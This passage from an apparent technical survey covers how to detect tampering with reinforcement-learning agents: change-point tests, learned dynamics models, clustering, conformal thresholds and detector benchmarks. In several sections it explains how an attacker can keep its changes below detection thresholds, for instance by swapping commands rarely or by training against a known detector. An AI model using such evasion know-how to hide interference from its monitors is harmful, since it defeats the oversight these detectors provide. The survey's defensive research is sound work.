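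The test fits its H1 to the observed data, so this H1 can always match noise slightly better than H0 does. Clean residuals therefore score 0.5 on average for any one starting time, whereas CUSUM's evidence drifts downwards, and the defender has to raise the threshold to compensate.

The test also needs more computation, because it generally cannot update its score from the previous one and has to refit its model of the attack for every possible starting time. The usual remedy, which Xie and colleagues describe, is to consider only a window of recent starting times. *Nearly second-order asymptotic optimality of sequential change-point detection with one-sample updates* (2017) replaces the full refit with a simple estimate that each new observation adjusts slightly.

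CUSUM and the standard GLR test also assume that the distribution of normal observations is known. *E-detectors* (2022) relaxes this assumption with scores that guarantee a minimum T even when the defender knows only that the distribution belongs to a given family and when observations depend on one another.

### The information rate of an altered action

Each state in an MDP affects the next, but CUSUM still works if it uses conditional probabilities, which in an MDP are the transition dynamics. Russo and Proutiere used this to work out how detectable an attack on the agent's commands is.

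Their attacker sees the state s and the command a, then executes a replacement ā with probability φ(ā|s,a). The defender sees states and commands but not replacements. From the defender's side, the environment now appears to follow the altered dynamics

P^φ(s'|s,a) = Σ_ā φ(ā|s,a) P(s'|s,ā)

Each step contributes ln[P^φ(s'|s,a)/P(s'|s,a)] to the log-likelihood ratio. The long-run average of this contribution under attack is the information rate:

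I = E[KL(P^φ(s,a), P(s,a))]

The average is over the states the system visits during the attack and the commands the policy gives in them. For large T, the shortest achievable delay is about ln(T)/I, and CUSUM again achieves it. The result assumes that the attacker's rule φ does not change over time and that the system keeps returning to all its states under every policy.

An attacker who randomly swaps the cart's "forward" command for "stay" two times in nine raises the apparent slip rate to 30%. This produces the same dynamics as the greased rail, so each forward command again gives the detector 0.154 nats of evidence. With T = 1,000, the delay is about 45 commands. If the attacker swaps every command, the cart never moves. It normally fails to move with probability 0.1, so each command gives ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats and the delay is about three commands. Swapping 4.5 times as often gives the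 detector 15 times as much evidence per command, so an attacker is much harder to detect when swapping less often.

The rate also depends on how the agent acts. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) stresses that, for changes in the environment, the policy determines the information rate and therefore the detection delay. If the cart is parked for half its steps, those steps provide no evidence about grease, and the rate drops to 0.077 nats per step. A defender could drive the cart more often to test the rail, but this would use some battery and time.

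Rewards can add evidence if they come from the environment and depend on the executed action. Russo and Proutiere show that the information rate then has a second term, the KL divergence between the altered and normal reward distributions. If normal rewards are deterministic, a single reward that differs from the normal value can be conclusive evidence of tampering.

A defender who cannot see the commands has less evidence. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a controller that judges a suspect actuator only from the sequence of states. Given unlimited time, the controller detects the actuator's deviation with certainty if the deviation changes the probabilities of moving between states. Otherwise, the states give it no evidence of the deviation. For example, if commands to drive the cart forward and back are equally likely, an attacker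 could reverse every command without the controller noticing.

### Why noise shelters an attacker

In a linear system with Gaussian noise, adding a fixed amount to the command shifts the next state by some amount d. The evidence per step is then d²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the heated room, d is 0.005 and σ is 0.01, so each step gives 0.125 nats and ln(T)/I is 55 steps. If σ were twice as large, the same attack would give 0.031 nats per step, and ln(T)/I would rise to 221 steps. Halving σ would reduce it to 14 steps.

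As the noise shrinks towards zero, the evidence per step grows without limit. In a deterministic environment, each combination of state and command has exactly one possible next state. An altered action either leads to that same state and produces no evidence, or leads to a different one and produces an impossible transition.

The cart has only a little noise, so the risk of detection depends on which command the attacker swaps in. If the attacker replaces "forward" with "stay", the result looks like a slip. If the attacker replaces it with "back", the cart moves to 39 cm nine times in ten. This never happens after a forward command, so the information rate is infinite.

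An attacker can also add noise. For linear systems, Russo and Proutiere compared the best attack that is a fixed function of the state with the best attack drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The random attack always did better on an objective that weighed detectability against damage. In a simulated two-dimensional system, placing more weight on damage raised both the damage and the information rate, and pushed the system towards instability, which no attacker could hide.

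### What the limit on lost value implies

Russo and Proutiere's limit on how much value an attack on commands can destroy contains no information rate:

max_s |V(s) − V^φ(s)| ≤ [2γR*/(1−γ)²] × max TV(P(·|s,a), P(·|s,ā))

Here V is the value under normal conditions, V^φ is the value under attack, and R* is the largest absolute value of a reward. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The maximum on the right is over all states and all pairs of actions.

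The discounted sum of future rewards lies between −R*/(1−γ) and R*/(1−γ), so changing the next-state probabilities once can lower the expected return by at most γ × 2R*/(1−γ) times the distance. The attacker can repeat this at every later step, and summing the discounted losses divides this bound by another (1−γ), which gives the constant.

The limit guarantees that harm stays small, whether or not the tampering is noticed, only if all actions have nearly the same effect. The two values always differ by at most 2R*/(1−γ), so the limit is uninformative once the distance reaches (1−γ)/γ. This threshold is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. For the cart, the distance between "forward" and "stay" is 0.9, which is above both thresholds.

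Russo and Proutiere note that the upper limit on the loss depends on the dynamics and not on the policy. They take this as a hint that a robust policy may not always exist, which would make detection preferable. The hint is weak because a loose upper limit can leave out the policy even if the actual loss depends on it.

In their model, an attack with an information rate of zero leaves the next-state probabilities unchanged for every state and command, so the agent loses nothing. Every harmful attack therefore has a positive rate, and CUSUM will eventually detect it if it continues unchanged, but the theory gives no useful limit on the harm done before then.

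Even this conclusion assumes that the reward depends on the states and the agent's own commands. Santi and colleagues instead let the reward depend on the executed action. Suppose the cart's motor had two settings that moved the cart identically, but one drained the battery twice as fast. An attacker could always select the wasteful setting, and the defender would find no trace of this in the cart's positions, however long they watched. The defender could fix this by recording the battery level as part of the state.

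### The inventory experiment

The simulated shop in Russo and Proutiere's inventory problem holds at most 35 items. Each day the agent decides how many to order. An order costs 3 plus 2 per item, storage costs 2 per item, and each sale brings in 4. Daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6. The attacker changes the size of the orders.

In this shop, random demand can hide a cut in the agent's order, but an increase risks exposing the attacker unless the original order would have filled the shop anyway. If the stock is 10 and the agent orders 8, tomorrow's stock cannot exceed 18. An attacker who changes the order to 10 risks a stock of 19 or 20 on a day with few customers, which would prove the tampering. Changing the order to 6 carries no such risk, because high demand could explain any shortfall.

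The size-limited attack could change each order by at most 3 items, and the information-limited attack had a maximum information rate of 0.21 nats per day. Russo and Proutiere chose these limits so that both attacks would do similar damage. The information-limited attack took roughly three times as long to detect. Both attacks began after the shop had settled into its long-run behaviour, and the results are averages over 100 simulations.

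If anything, the set-up favoured the size-limited attack, because Russo and Proutiere restricted its choices to keep its information rate finite. A limit on size alone would not guarantee that. However, the test used one small simulated problem, and their CUSUM detector knew the exact transition probabilities under each attack.

They also ran a GLR test that had to estimate those probabilities. It kept 38 scores, one for the last 5 days, one for the last 10, and so on up to 190. Even 190 days is not much data for estimating how a shop with 36 possible stock levels behaves.

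A third attack had to pick one fixed replacement for each situation and was penalized for being detectable. Depending on the penalty, its information rate was either about 0.56 or zero. The attack with the 0.21 limit could choose at random which orders to replace, so it could settle on an intermediate rate that was less conspicuous than 0.56.

### The least detectable attack as a measure of exposure

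A defender can turn this analysis around and calculate how well an attacker could hide while causing a given loss. Russo and Proutiere do this with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. Its unknowns are the long-run shares of steps, ξ(s,a,ā), on which the system is in state s, the agent commands a and the attacker executes ā. The program minimises

Σ ξ(s,a,ā) KL(P(s,ā), P(s,a))

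while requiring that the shares agree with the policy and the dynamics, that the average reward is no higher than a chosen level ρ, and that no swap causes an impossible transition. Repeating the calculation for different values of ρ gives a curve of detectability against loss. A defender could draw this curve for several policies and weigh their normal performance against how exposed they are.

However, the quantity in the program is only an upper bound on the information rate. It is calculated as if the defender knew, for each swap, that the step had been tampered with. The defender actually sees a mixture of tampered and untampered steps, which resembles the normal dynamics more closely. Russo and Proutiere use the bound because the true rate would make the problem much harder to solve.

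The difference can be large. For the attacker who replaces two "forward" commands in nine with "stay", the program gives 2/9 × 2.3 = 0.51 nats per step, but the true rate is 0.154. With T = 1,000, a defender who trusted the program would expect an alarm after about 14 commands, when the shortest achievable delay is about 45. The curve can help rank policies, but it is unsafe as a guarantee because it understates how well an attacker can hide.

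All of these calculations also require P. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) notes that Russo and Proutiere's notion of detectability needs an accurate world model because it rests on inconsistencies in the transition dynamics. Detection is also possible without a model. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* proves that its model-free detector matches the efficiency of model-based ones to within a constant factor as the amount of data grows. That factor could still matter a great deal to a defender with only a few seconds.

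A defender who uses a model can get many more false alarms from a small error in it. If the formula for the heated room is wrong by 0.0025, a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, and the error has the same sign as the expected attack, clean residuals no longer push the CUSUM score down. The score then reaches the threshold by chance more often, and false alarms come about every 95 steps instead of every 1,000.

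## Detecting tampering with a learned model of the environment

The defender of the heated room knows the formula for its temperature. Nobody can write such a formula for a walking robot or a video game, so the defender has to fit a reference model to recorded data. If an attacker was already active when the defender collected the data, the model learns the altered dynamics as normal.

### The common procedure

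Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, write down as an algorithm what most such detectors do, with variations:

1. Run the trained policy in the clean environment and record the transitions.
2. Fit a model to most of them that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Measure the model's errors on the remaining clean transitions and choose a threshold from them.
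4. In deployment, predict each next state and score the observed one by its distance from the prediction.
5. Raise an alarm when a score, or a running total of scores, exceeds the threshold.

The threshold has to be set on separate data because a model predicts the transitions it was trained on more accurately than new ones, so training errors would give a threshold that is too low. Haider and colleagues recorded 50 runs for each task, trained on 90% of the data and used the rest to set the threshold.

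Choosing the threshold is hard. The defender can use the largest error in the clean validation data. If transitions were independent, the error on a new clean transition would exceed the largest of n earlier errors with probability 1/(n+1), so this threshold rises as the defender collects more data. Haider and colleagues saw this problem with a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, whose runs last 1,000 steps. They measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the detector catches most disturbed transitions and most of its alarms are correct. On HalfCheetah, using the largest error as the threshold gave an F1 of 0.60, and using the average error gave 0.83. On a pole-balancing task with 200-step runs, the largest error gave 0.92 and the average gave only 0.62. A fixed percentile of the clean errors would at least not rise with the amount of data.

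The clean data should also include some mistakes. If an agent always takes its best route, the data covers only that route, and every transition after a small deviation looks unfamiliar. Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues therefore made their agents act at random 10% of the time while recording data for *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*.

### Recurrent quantile predictions

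Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, predict each sensor feature only from earlier readings, not from the agent's actions. Their network learns quantiles of the next reading. For example, the next reading falls below the 10% quantile one time in ten. Feeding the network random quantile levels produces random samples of the next reading, so it can represent distributions of any shape.

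The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from step to step. When Danesh and Fern replaced this memory with a fixed window of recent readings, the average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on one task and from 0.87 to 0.80 on another. The full detector draws eight samples from each of five networks, and its score is the average absolute difference between the samples and the actual reading.

The detector was trained on 10,000 clean runs in each of seven simulated environments, then tested on eight kinds of fault. Four affected the sensors: added noise, readings stuck at zero, a wrong scale and a slow drift. The other four changed the dynamics through wind from either side, different gravity or altered body parts. For sensor faults, the AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in six environments and 0.74 in the seventh. For altered dynamics, it was between 0.78 and 0.87.

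The missing actions may explain part of this gap, because Danesh and Fern simulated wind by changing the agent's actions before they took effect. The problem is clearer with a fault in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark that exaggerates the system's movement only when the agent takes one particular action. A detector that includes actions finds the same error every time that action occurs, whereas one that ignores them receives occasional odd movements.

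Danesh and Fern also tried predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead, which helped with slow sensor drift. In the heated room, for example, a constant shift of 0.05 in the readings leaves a one-step residual of only half a standard deviation. Over ten steps the room loses about two thirds of its extra warmth, so a prediction that starts from a shifted reading leaves a residual of 0.033. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.022, so the residual is now 1.5 standard deviations. However, a ten-step prediction takes ten steps to check, which delays detection. The longer horizons made detection worse for a sensor stuck at zero, which shows up at once.

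Danesh and Fern fed the scores into CUSUM to raise alarms. The average delay was between 2.6 and 7.3 steps, but the detector also raised alarms on 7% to 17% of clean steps. If false alarms occurred independently on 10% of steps, one would occur by chance within about ten steps of the start of an attack, on average, so the short delays are weak evidence of quick detection. Danesh and Fern say the false-alarm rate must fall by orders of magnitude before the method is practical.

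### An ensemble of probabilistic models

The detector of Haider and colleagues, called PEDM, does use the action. Each of its neural networks outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every feature of the next state, and training minimises

½ ln σ²(s,a) + (s' − μ(s,a))² / (2σ²(s,a))

A larger variance reduces the penalty for errors in the second term but increases the first term, so the network learns to predict a wide spread only where outcomes vary. In the heated room, it should learn a standard deviation of 0.01.

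A network can still be wrong where it has seen little data. PEDM therefore uses five networks, each trained from different random initial weights on a different resample of the transitions. For each new step, every network draws 200 samples of the next state. The detector computes the mean squared difference between each of the 1,000 samples and the observed state and keeps the smallest, so one accurate sample is enough for a transition to pass as normal.

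In the heated room, 1,000 samples would typically reach about 3.2 standard deviations either side of the prediction. A reading that jumps by 0.05 is five standard deviations from the prediction and about 0.018 from the nearest sample. An altered heater command moves the temperature by only 0.005, which leaves it among the samples and almost as close to the nearest one as it would be without an attack. The smallest error can therefore reveal large jumps, but it barely changes in response to small shifts. Haider and colleagues point out that, with enough samples, it would approach zero even for abnormal transitions. They did not observe this in their tasks, where the states had between 5 and 23 features and the samples were spread much more thinly.

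Haider and colleagues compared this score with two alternatives. The first, the probability that the model assigned to the observed state, did almost as well on the pole-balancing task (0.95 against 0.96) but worse on HalfCheetah (0.84 against 0.93), because small errors in many features can make even a normal state look extremely improbable. The second, the disagreement among the samples, reached AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.74, so a defender can't count on disagreement in an ensemble to show when its predictions are unreliable. They suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake on abnormal states.

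The tests covered four simulated tasks and five kinds of disturbance: heavier bodies, scaled commands, shifted commands, noisy commands and an external push. Each disturbance began at a random moment and lasted until the end of the run. For severe disturbances, PEDM's AUROC was 0.96 on pole balancing, 0.93 on HalfCheetah, and 0.85 and 0.90 on the two robot-arm tasks.

In the pole-balancing task, the policy corrected the severe disturbances so well that its reward fell by only 2% and the pole stayed in familiar positions. PEDM, which uses a learned dynamics model, could still detect that the commands were not having their usual effect. The other detectors in the comparison scored between 0.39 and 0.65. On HalfCheetah, however, a far simpler method matched PEDM by measuring the distance from each new transition to the nearest ones in the clean data.

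### Predicting images and comparing actions

Residuals are less useful for camera images, where even a small change can be harmful. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares the policy's action probabilities instead. A model predicts the current video frame from the preceding frames and actions. The policy processes both the predicted frame and the received one, and the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.9 on the predicted frame and 0.2 on the received one, and "down" otherwise, the total is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

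The tested attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, and the frame predictor's errors would probably hide it. But the attacker chose the changes to alter the policy's decision, so the action probabilities differ even when the images are nearly identical. A false image that does not affect the decision will go undetected, which is usually harmless at that step.

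Lin and colleagues trained a predictor on a million frames for each of five Atari games. They attacked half the steps at random, using three methods to generate the false images. Their detector compared favourably with three others that examine one image at a time. They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, because including failed attempts would have obscured the detector's accuracy. The distance also stayed high through attacks lasting 200 frames, even though the predictor was then working from altered frames. After an alarm, the agent can act on the predicted frame, which preserved much of its performance in their tests.

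All of this assumed an attacker who knew the policy but not the detector. An attacker who knew both could also look for images that mislead the frame predictor. Lin and colleagues argue that this attacker would have to start several frames earlier and would be easier to spot, but they did not test this claim, and they call the problem open.

### Comparing transitions with stored ones

A defender can also check, without prediction, whether a whole transition resembles any in the clean data. Villanueva and colleagues estimated the density of clean transitions (s, a, s', r) in the space of possible transitions. They set the alarm threshold at the lowest density of any clean transition, which requires no examples of attacks. However, they used the same transitions to estimate the density and set the threshold, so new clean transitions may fall below it and trigger false alarms.

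These methods depend heavily on how the defender scales the variables, because the distance between two transitions combines positions, speeds and rewards, which have different units. One method estimates density by counting the stored transitions within a fixed radius. In pole-balancing runs where the attacker altered about half the steps, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on clean and attacked steps) was 1.00 with each feature scaled to its observed range and 0.63 with scaling by standard deviation. The reverse held for a car climbing a hill, where accuracy was 0.63 with scaling by range and 1.00 with scaling by standard deviation.

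Majadas, García and Fernández (2024) developed this approach further in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*. They treat the start of an attack as a change from the normal MDP to a second one with different transition dynamics, different rewards or both. They use k-means to group about 25,000 clean transitions into up to 1,024 clusters. The detector then measures the distance from each new transition to the nearest cluster centre. This reduces each transition from many variables to a single number, which makes a change in the stream easier to find.

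A three-by-three maze shows why the detector stores transitions and not just states. Whenever the agent enters the middle square, the attacker reports a different square that the agent also visits on a normal run. A detector that checks only states misses the attack, but one that checks transitions flags it immediately because the reported move never occurs in the clean data.

The simplest version of the method raises an alarm when a transition is further from the cluster's centre than the cluster's members are on average. With this rule, Majadas and colleagues report accuracies for five attacks of 0.84 to 1.00 in a grid world, 0.69 to 0.86 for pole balancing, 0.61 to 0.80 for the hill-climbing car and 0.83 to 1.00 for a two-link pendulum. However, unless all members of a cluster are equally far from its centre, some clean training transitions exceed the threshold. Because the detector stops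 the agent at the first alarm, it would often stop an agent that nobody had attacked. Majadas and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds and suggest choosing one by its balance of true and false alarms.

An even simpler detector, *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), uses only two statistics, one of them an average over the run, and matches or beats heavier detectors with about 1/600 of the computation.

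### A guarantee for conformal detection

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) combine a generative model with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares each new score with a set of earlier ones. One half of their model, a conditional variational autoencoder, compresses the new state into a short random code, and the other half reconstructs the state from that code and the previous state. The action is not an input, because they assume the policy determines it. Transitions that were common in training should be easy to reconstruct.

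The detector has N such networks, five in the experiments. Prashant and colleagues run the agent for M clean steps and sort the M × N reconstruction errors from smallest to largest. The user chooses a δ between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the error at position ⌊δMN⌋ in the sorted list. The detector flags a new transition if all N of its errors are at or above the threshold.

The stated guarantee is a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, assuming the calibration set is large enough and representative of the scores encountered in training. With δ = 0.05, the detector should flag 95% of abnormal transitions.

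These assumptions are not enough, because the calibration set contains only clean errors and so doesn't show how large the errors on tampered transitions will be. The threshold does determine how often clean transitions are flagged. With δ = 0.05, only 5% of clean errors lie below it, so a single network would flag 95% of clean transitions. If tampering never makes errors smaller, the network would also flag at least 95% of tampered transitions, but so would a detector that flagged transitions at random 95% of the time.

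Even this weak guarantee can fail with five networks, because the detector flags a transition only when all five errors reach the threshold. If the errors were independent, it would flag 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of clean transitions and the same share of any tampered transitions that the networks reconstruct equally well. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high true-positive rate produces many false positives, and they use several networks to reduce them.

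Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on false alarms. A defender who tolerates a false-alarm probability α sorts n clean calibration errors from smallest to largest and sets the threshold to the error at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. For n = 999 and α = 0.01, this is the 990th error. The error of a new clean transition then exceeds the threshold with probability at most 0.01, provided that it and the calibration errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Successive steps of one run generally violate this condition. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee does not limit how many attacks the detector misses.

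The experimental results do not depend on the guarantee, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. Prashant and colleagues tested 2,000 runs in each of four environments. Half the runs were clean, and the rest had altered physics or perturbed actions. Their detector's AUROC on these changes was between 0.73 and 0.81. PEDM scored between 0.65 and 0.80 on the same tests.

An autoencoder also differs from a forward model in that it receives the suspect state as input. A flexible enough network may therefore reproduce a false state accurately. The same concern applies to the detector for simulated robots in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022). The detector reconstructs sequences of observations without using actions, and raises an alarm when the largest error in any feature exceeds a threshold.

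### Why a large residual is ambiguous

Tampering is only one possible reason for a large residual. The table gives examples from a heated room, where the defender has learned the room's dynamics from data.

| Cause of a large residual | Example | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | An attacker changes the readings | Altered software or an intrusion in the network logs |
| A fault | The thermometer is wearing out | An inspection of the thermometer |
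| A new situation | The room is colder than in any clean run | The distance to the nearest clean states and actions |
| A hard-to-predict transition | Someone opens a door at random times | The spread of outcomes in similar clean transitions |
| A poor model | The network never learned the effect of the highest setting | Equally large residuals at that setting in clean data |

With enough clean data, a defender can at least partly distinguish the last three causes from an attack, but often can't distinguish a fault from one. If a worn thermometer and an attacker change the readings in the same way, the recorded transitions are the same, and the defender has to look elsewhere for the cause. Most of the experiments above tested faults and changes in physics. Haider and colleagues, Danesh and Fern, and Prashant and colleagues did not test an attacker who chose the disturbance to avoid detection.

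Majadas and colleagues' clustering detector had trouble with new situations. One of the attacks steers the agent into a part of the environment it has never visited and then stops. The detector keeps flagging the genuine transitions that follow because the clean data contains nothing similar. The defender learns that something has gone wrong but could easily misjudge how long the attack lasted.

Predictability also changes within a run. Mittag and colleagues found that learned models' errors typically rise later in a run, especially near its end or when the robot touches something. One threshold for the whole run may therefore be too low for a landing and too high for the flight before it. If the defender compares late steps only with earlier steps in the same run, this normal rise can look like the start of an attack.

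The beginning of a run can be just as misleading. In the pole-balancing task and one of the robot-arm tasks of Haider and colleagues, the system moves quickly into a stable position and stays there. Detectors that look for rare states gave these first steps higher anomaly scores than the disturbed steps later on. With very small disturbances, some had AUROCs as low as 0.23, much worse than guessing.

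### The floor set by model error

With a learned model, each residual is the sum of environment noise, model error and the effect of any tampering. The defender observes only this sum, so an attack whose effect is small compared with the noise and model error can stay hidden.

If the model's error varies at random from step to step, it acts as extra noise. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 0.02 in the heated room, twice that of the real noise. The two together have a standard deviation of 0.022. For the altered heater command and T = 1,000, ln(T)/I rises from 55 steps to 276, so the defender can still detect the attack by waiting longer.

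A systematic error is worse. Suppose the defender knows only that the model's average error lies between −0.0025 and 0.0025. The average residual is 0.0025 if the error is 0.0025 and nobody is attacking, but also if the error is −0.0025 and an attacker is adding 0.005 through the heater. The defender cannot tell these cases apart, however long they watch.

The defender can lower this floor only by measuring the model's error on clean data. Averaging 400 clean residuals from the heated room would estimate a constant error with a standard deviation of 0.0005, a tenth of the attack's effect. But a neural network's error varies across states and actions, so the defender needs clean data from every region the agent may visit, and a robot with 20 sensor readings has far too many regions to cover.

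Many detectors discard the direction of the residual, which makes small shifts even harder to detect. In the heated room, a shift of half a standard deviation stands out by three standard deviations after 36 steps if the detector averages the residuals. Averaging their squares takes about 290 steps, because the positive and negative noise no longer cancels. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) instead uses the bias in a transition model's behaviour to detect subtle changes, and reports a low false-positive rate in preliminary tests on a driving simulator.

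Experiments show that small changes can escape detection. When Haider and colleagues changed commands or physical properties by 1%, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, which is close to chance. It also had trouble with slow sensor drift, scoring 0.57 on pole balancing, although it scored at least 0.87 on every other sensor fault. Lin and colleagues tested their Pong frame predictor at six stages of training and found that the more accurate it was, the better it detected attacks.

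Haider and colleagues consider the missed 1% changes tolerable because these changes altered the agent's reward by at most 1%. That is reasonable for accidental disturbances but less reassuring for attacks, because an attacker can save small changes for the moments when they do the most damage. Haider and colleagues also left out cases in which the environment changes greatly but the reward does not, although they note that such cases are possible.

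### Detecting a compromised teammate

Sometimes the attacker controls one agent in a team. The compromised agent's actions still have their normal effects, so every transition is consistent with the dynamics and the detectors above cannot detect the attack. The other agents can instead check whether its actions are still consistent with its policy.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a recurrent network for every teammate. After the team has finished learning, each network learns to predict the teammate's next action from what its own agent observes. At every step the detector computes

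ln[p(action taken) / p(most likely action)]

and averages the results over a window of recent steps. An average below a threshold marks the teammate as compromised.

Suppose the network predicts that a teammate will go forward with probability 0.7, stay with probability 0.2 and go back with probability 0.1. Going forward scores 0, staying scores −1.25 and going back scores −1.95. A normal teammate averages −0.45 in such situations, while one that always goes back averages −1.95. If all actions are equally likely, each scores 0, so the step provides no evidence. This slowed detection in a simulated game of tag, where the first few moves are almost random.

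Kazari and colleagues tested detection in two StarCraft II battles, a game of tag and a food-gathering task. The AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 against an attacker who directly chose the worst actions for the team, and between 0.87 and 1.00 against one who misled the teammate with false observations. In the larger battle, which had ten units on a side and lasted up to 150 steps, detection took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

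They then trained attackers who knew the detector and were penalised for low scores. In the two battles and the game of tag, these attackers could avoid detection only by acting much like the normal teammate, which limited the harm they did. In food gathering, however, an attacker did as much damage as the unrestricted one, and the team detected it in only about 20% of runs. Kazari and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The agents' observations may have too little in common for them to judge each other's behaviour, or the task may need such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

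## How well these detectors perform and how tests can mislead

Published scores for PEDM, the recurrent quantile predictor and the clustering methods come from different tasks and faults, so they do not show which method works best. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues ran fifteen detectors on the same data. They compared the scores carefully, because a careless comparison can make a nearly useless detector look excellent.

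### What AUROC measures

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the trade-off between misses and false alarms over all thresholds. The curve plots the share of tampered steps the detector flags against the share of clean steps it flags, with one point for each threshold.

The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen tampered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half, so you can calculate it by counting pairs. Suppose three clean steps score 1, 2 and 4, and three tampered steps score 3, 5 and 6. The tampered step scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89.

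AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are or on which threshold the defender picks, so it is convenient for comparing detectors. But a detector can rank steps well and still raise its alarms too late. In Mittag and colleagues' July 2026 tests with OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM had the highest average AUROC over nine faults, 0.874, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. A detector that used simple statistics of recent readings had an AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps.

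### Fifteen detectors on the same faults

The November comparison used six simulated environments: a lunar lander, a two-link pendulum, three walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. In each environment, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies from different random starting points and repeated the experiment for each policy. They treated each policy as a single observation in their statistics because all runs of one policy share its learned behavior.

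Of the nine kinds of fault the researchers considered, only four passed their checks in all six environments: random noise in the readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift and widening of all the readings, and a stuck actuator. Each fault began a third of the way through the run. The researchers set five strengths for each fault by measuring how much it altered the recorded data. They did this before running any detector, so they could not choose strengths that favoured their own method, ACTI.

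The table gives averages over all environments, faults and strengths.

| Detector | What it checks | AUROC | Clean steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty ones | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Transitions, predicted forwards and backwards | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | Transitions, predicted by an ensemble | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Forward error | Transitions, predicted by one network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
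| Mahalanobis distance | Each state on its own | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM on states | Accumulated deviations of the readings | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the average clean state, adjusting for each variable's normal spread and the correlations between variables. It does not use the previous state or the action, so its lower score supports the idea that transitions contain evidence of interference that single states lack.

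CUSUM's poor result is consistent with the theory that it is the fastest test. That theory applies to a CUSUM that adds up log-likelihood ratios calculated from the known dynamics. The version in this comparison adds up each reading's deviation from its clean average. A lander starts high and ends on the ground, so its readings stay far from their average for long periods in every normal run.

A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. ACTI's AUROC is 0.958, but to catch 95% of the faulty steps, it has to flag 12.8% of the clean ones. On a robot that acts ten times a second, that is more than one false alarm every second.

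The detectors differed most on weak faults. At the lowest of the five fault strengths, ACTI's AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. At the highest strengths, the AUROCs of the detectors that use transition models differed by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

### Which parts of ACTI matter

ACTI stands for Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility. It uses two neural networks trained on clean runs. One predicts how the state will change, given the current state and the commanded action. The other starts from the next state and the same action and predicts the step back to the current state. The detector then compares how probable the recorded transition is under each model:

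i = ln q_forward(s'|s,a) − ln q_backward(s|s',a)

Some normal transitions, such as a foot hitting the ground, are hard to predict in either direction, so both probabilities are low. Mittag and colleagues hoped that subtracting one log probability from the other would cancel this shared difficulty and leave only the effect of the fault.

Next, the detector compares i with its normal value at the same step of a run:

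z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i at step t in clean runs. If i averages 2 at step 300, with a standard deviation of 0.5, values of 3.5 and 0.5 both give z = 3. The detector ignores the sign of the deviation because faults can raise or lower i. In Breakout, the absolute deviation reached an AUROC of 0.922, while i itself reached 0.491, no better than chance. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

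The researchers changed these steps one at a time to find out which ones helped. They measured the last two effects below only at the middle fault strength.

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the models the action | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Add the backward model to the forward one | −0.002, not significant | 2.2 steps longer |
| Use a separate normal value for each step of the run | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
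| Average 20 scores instead of using one | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |

The backward model, which inspired the detector's name, brought no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward model raised alarms sooner and had slightly better average precision, which is higher when fewer clean steps are among the highest scores. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that comparing each step with its own normal value may already remove the shared difficulty. The two networks also learn from the same transitions, so the backward model may add little new information.

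Averaging had the largest effect on AUROC, raising it from 0.929 to 0.969, for the same reason that it exposes a small steady offset in the heated room. It also increased the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. A defender who can't wait four extra steps could use a shorter window.

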